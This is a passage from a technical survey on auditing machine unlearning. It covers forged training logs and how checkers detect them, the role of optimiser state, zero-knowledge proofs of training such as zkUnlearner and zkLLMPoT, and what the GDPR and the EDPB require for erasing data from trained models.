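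In their experiments, they trained LeNet-5, a small network, on handwritten digits with plain SGD. With minibatches of 1,000 examples, they found substitutes whose updates differed from the real updates by about $10^{-6}$.

They conclude that if a definition of unlearning depends only on the weights, an owner could satisfy it by doing nothing. An auditor can check only a claim about the procedure, and only if the owner ran it in a way that outsiders can inspect. They say unlearning is not well-defined without such inspection. This is too strong for the leave-one-out effect, which is well defined once we specify the counterfactual run, but the weights do not contain enough information to identify which run took place.

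### How closely a substitute matches

Whether a false log would pass depends on how its errors compare with those of honest recomputation. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. For LeNet on handwritten digits with minibatches of 1,000, recomputing an honest step gave an error of about $10^{-8}$ on the same type of processor and $10^{-7}$ on a different one. The earlier figure of $10^{-6}$ is 10 to 100 times larger than these.

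They then tested substitutes on several small models. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit number format that stores fewer digits than float16.

| What the false log replaces | Number format | Error compared with the largest honest error |
|---|---|---|
| The whole minibatch | 32-bit or float16 | At least 10,000 times larger |
| The whole minibatch | Bfloat16 | About 100 times larger |
| One example | 32-bit or float16 | From 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
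| One example in 100 | Bfloat16 | From about equal to 10 times larger |

A careful checker would therefore catch false logs that replace whole minibatches. Logs that replace a single example are harder to catch, and most deletion requests depend on that case. Errors were smallest when the model had a low loss on the example, because its gradient was small and replacing it changed little. But a false log has to replace every use of the example, including early ones when its loss was usually high, so it passes only if the worst match is close enough.

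The checker also has to choose a threshold for how much error to accept. With settings that force a fixed order of addition, recomputing on the original type of processor gave no error, but recomputing on another type gave errors of about $10^{-6}$. A checker who set the threshold at $10^{-8}$ after testing only one type of processor could reject a genuine log from another. A looser threshold avoids this but accepts more false logs. Suliman and colleagues consider a carefully measured threshold adequate against existing attacks, although recomputing every step may be impractical for large language models.

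Theory supports part of the reply. Suliman and colleagues prove that in a fully connected network, two different labelled examples never have exactly the same gradient. Two different larger minibatches can, but the substitute minibatch may not consist of valid images. The researchers conjecture that finding a valid substitute is computationally infeasible.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that the volume of approximate substitutes for an example shrinks at least as fast as $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error in the gradient, $d$ is the number of input values and $r$ counts the directions in which changing the input hardly changes the gradient. If $d-r$ is 20, making the allowed error ten times smaller reduces the upper bound on that volume by a factor of 10 billion.

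That makes a random substitute extremely unlikely, but real datasets contain copies. If two photographs of the rare bird are identical, a log that lists one in place of the other gives exactly the right result at every step, so recomputing the steps cannot show which one the owner used.

### What optimiser state and batch statistics change

The argument and the reply both analyse plain SGD, so their application to momentum, Adam and batch normalisation is a matter of inference.

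A checker should have more to compare if it has the optimiser state as well as the weights. With heavy-ball momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient error of 0.001 changes the weights by only 0.00001 at that step but changes the momentum buffer by the full 0.001. Rounding errors in the gradient would also be larger in the buffer, so the advantage may be modest. It would come mainly from avoiding the extra rounding when the optimiser adds a tiny update to a much larger weight.

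A log of weights alone is less informative when the model is trained with Adam. At Adam's first step, minibatch gradients of 1 and 3 move a weight equally far, so a checker can't tell from the weights which gradient was used. The moments would differ, however. The first moment would be 0.1 for a gradient of 1 and 0.3 for a gradient of 3, and the second would be 0.001 and 0.009. With heavy-ball momentum, a checker who knows the learning rate and weight decay can calculate the buffer from two consecutive sets of weights. One change in a weight does not determine both of Adam's moments, so the log has to record them or let the checker recompute them from the start of training.

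The theorem assumes that the optimiser averages updates computed separately for each example. Batch normalisation breaks this assumption, because replacing one example also changes the gradients of the others in its minibatch. This should make a close match harder to find, but it would not help the checker in the limit of very large minibatches, where the means and variances of different minibatches also become nearly identical.

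Running statistics provide another check. With the common setting described earlier, a difference of 0.01 between two minibatch means changes the stored mean by 0.001, far more than ordinary rounding error. The checker would need the statistics from each step, since an owner can refit them at the end.

Weight decay should help neither side, since it does not depend on the minibatch.

### Proving the procedure

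Cryptography can prove that a computation took place, so a checker doesn't have to trust a log. The owner first publishes commitments to the training data and the model, which hide their contents but prevent later changes. The owner then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that training on the committed data produced the committed model, without revealing either.

*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts such proofs to deletion. The owner gives each example a committed bit, which is 1 if training uses the example and 0 if someone has asked to delete it. Training multiplies each example's prediction error by its bit, so a zero removes that example's term from the gradient. The owner retrains the model and proves that every step used the bits correctly. Later requests can change a 1 to a 0 but not back.

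The proof also sets one of the rules for defining the counterfactual run, because the calculation divides by the number of remaining examples. But in a batch-normalised network, a zero bit would probably leave the example in the batch statistics, just as the zero loss weights described earlier do. The experiments do not test this, since they use only linear regression and a small neural network.

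A correct proof of training does not rule out substitute minibatches. Wang and colleagues stop the owner from choosing convenient ones by selecting minibatches with a verifiable random function, whose output anyone can check but the owner cannot control. For 1,024 examples in minibatches of ten, the owner then has about 103 minibatches per epoch to choose from, instead of more than $10^{23}$.

Near-duplicates remain a problem. The system can flag retained examples whose gradients are very close to the deleted example's, but those examples may belong to someone else who wants them kept. Wang and colleagues leave open what the owner should do in that case.

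Proving is fast only because the models are tiny. For one step on 50 examples, a proof took 0.37 seconds for linear regression and 0.94 seconds for a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. Checking took 0.2 seconds, and the proof occupied 192 bytes. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so proving 10,000 steps of the network's training would take about 2.6 hours. The system supports gradient descent on the full dataset, on single examples and on minibatches, but its update rules do not include momentum or Adam.

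Momentum should add fairly little computation, as it needs one more multiplication and addition per weight. Adam also needs a square root and a division, which are awkward for proof systems built from additions and multiplications of whole numbers. More generally, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single prediction because training runs for a long time, carries state from step to step and often uses randomness.

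One paper, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), does claim to cover AdamW. It reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per step when fine-tuning small added matrices in a language model, or about five to nine hours for 1,000 steps. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper contains long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing. Its proofs also start from a public model and cannot show that this model was never trained on the deleted text.

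Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving every backward pass of a large language model is impractical with current techniques. They cite an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days.

Their own system needs less computation because it proves a different claim. The owner commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses some text, and the owner proves the model's loss on that text. Proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The system handles layer normalisation and RMSNorm, but not the optimiser. An auditor could use it to measure the loss on a deleted text and be sure the owner had not faked the result. But this is still evidence about outputs, with the same limits as any other membership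 test.

Even a complete proof of retraining applies only to the committed model. The owner could keep the old model and use it to serve customers, so a checker also needs evidence of which model customers are using.

### What European law asks for

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay. It applies on grounds such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, and has several exceptions. It does not mention trained models or the influence of training data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a trained model is not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set and the likelihood of obtaining it through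 queries must both be insignificant. Regulators judge this case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

This standard concerns what people can get out of a model, so extraction and membership tests bear on it more directly than the distance between the model's weights and those from a counterfactual run, though these tests are weak evidence of erasure. The opinion mentions unlearning as a possible safeguard but sets no technical test for it. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, regulators can order deletion of the data or even the model. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR left Article 17 unchanged. It would require the removal of sensitive data found in a model, such as health information, or, if removal took disproportionate effort, measures to keep the data out of the model's outputs.
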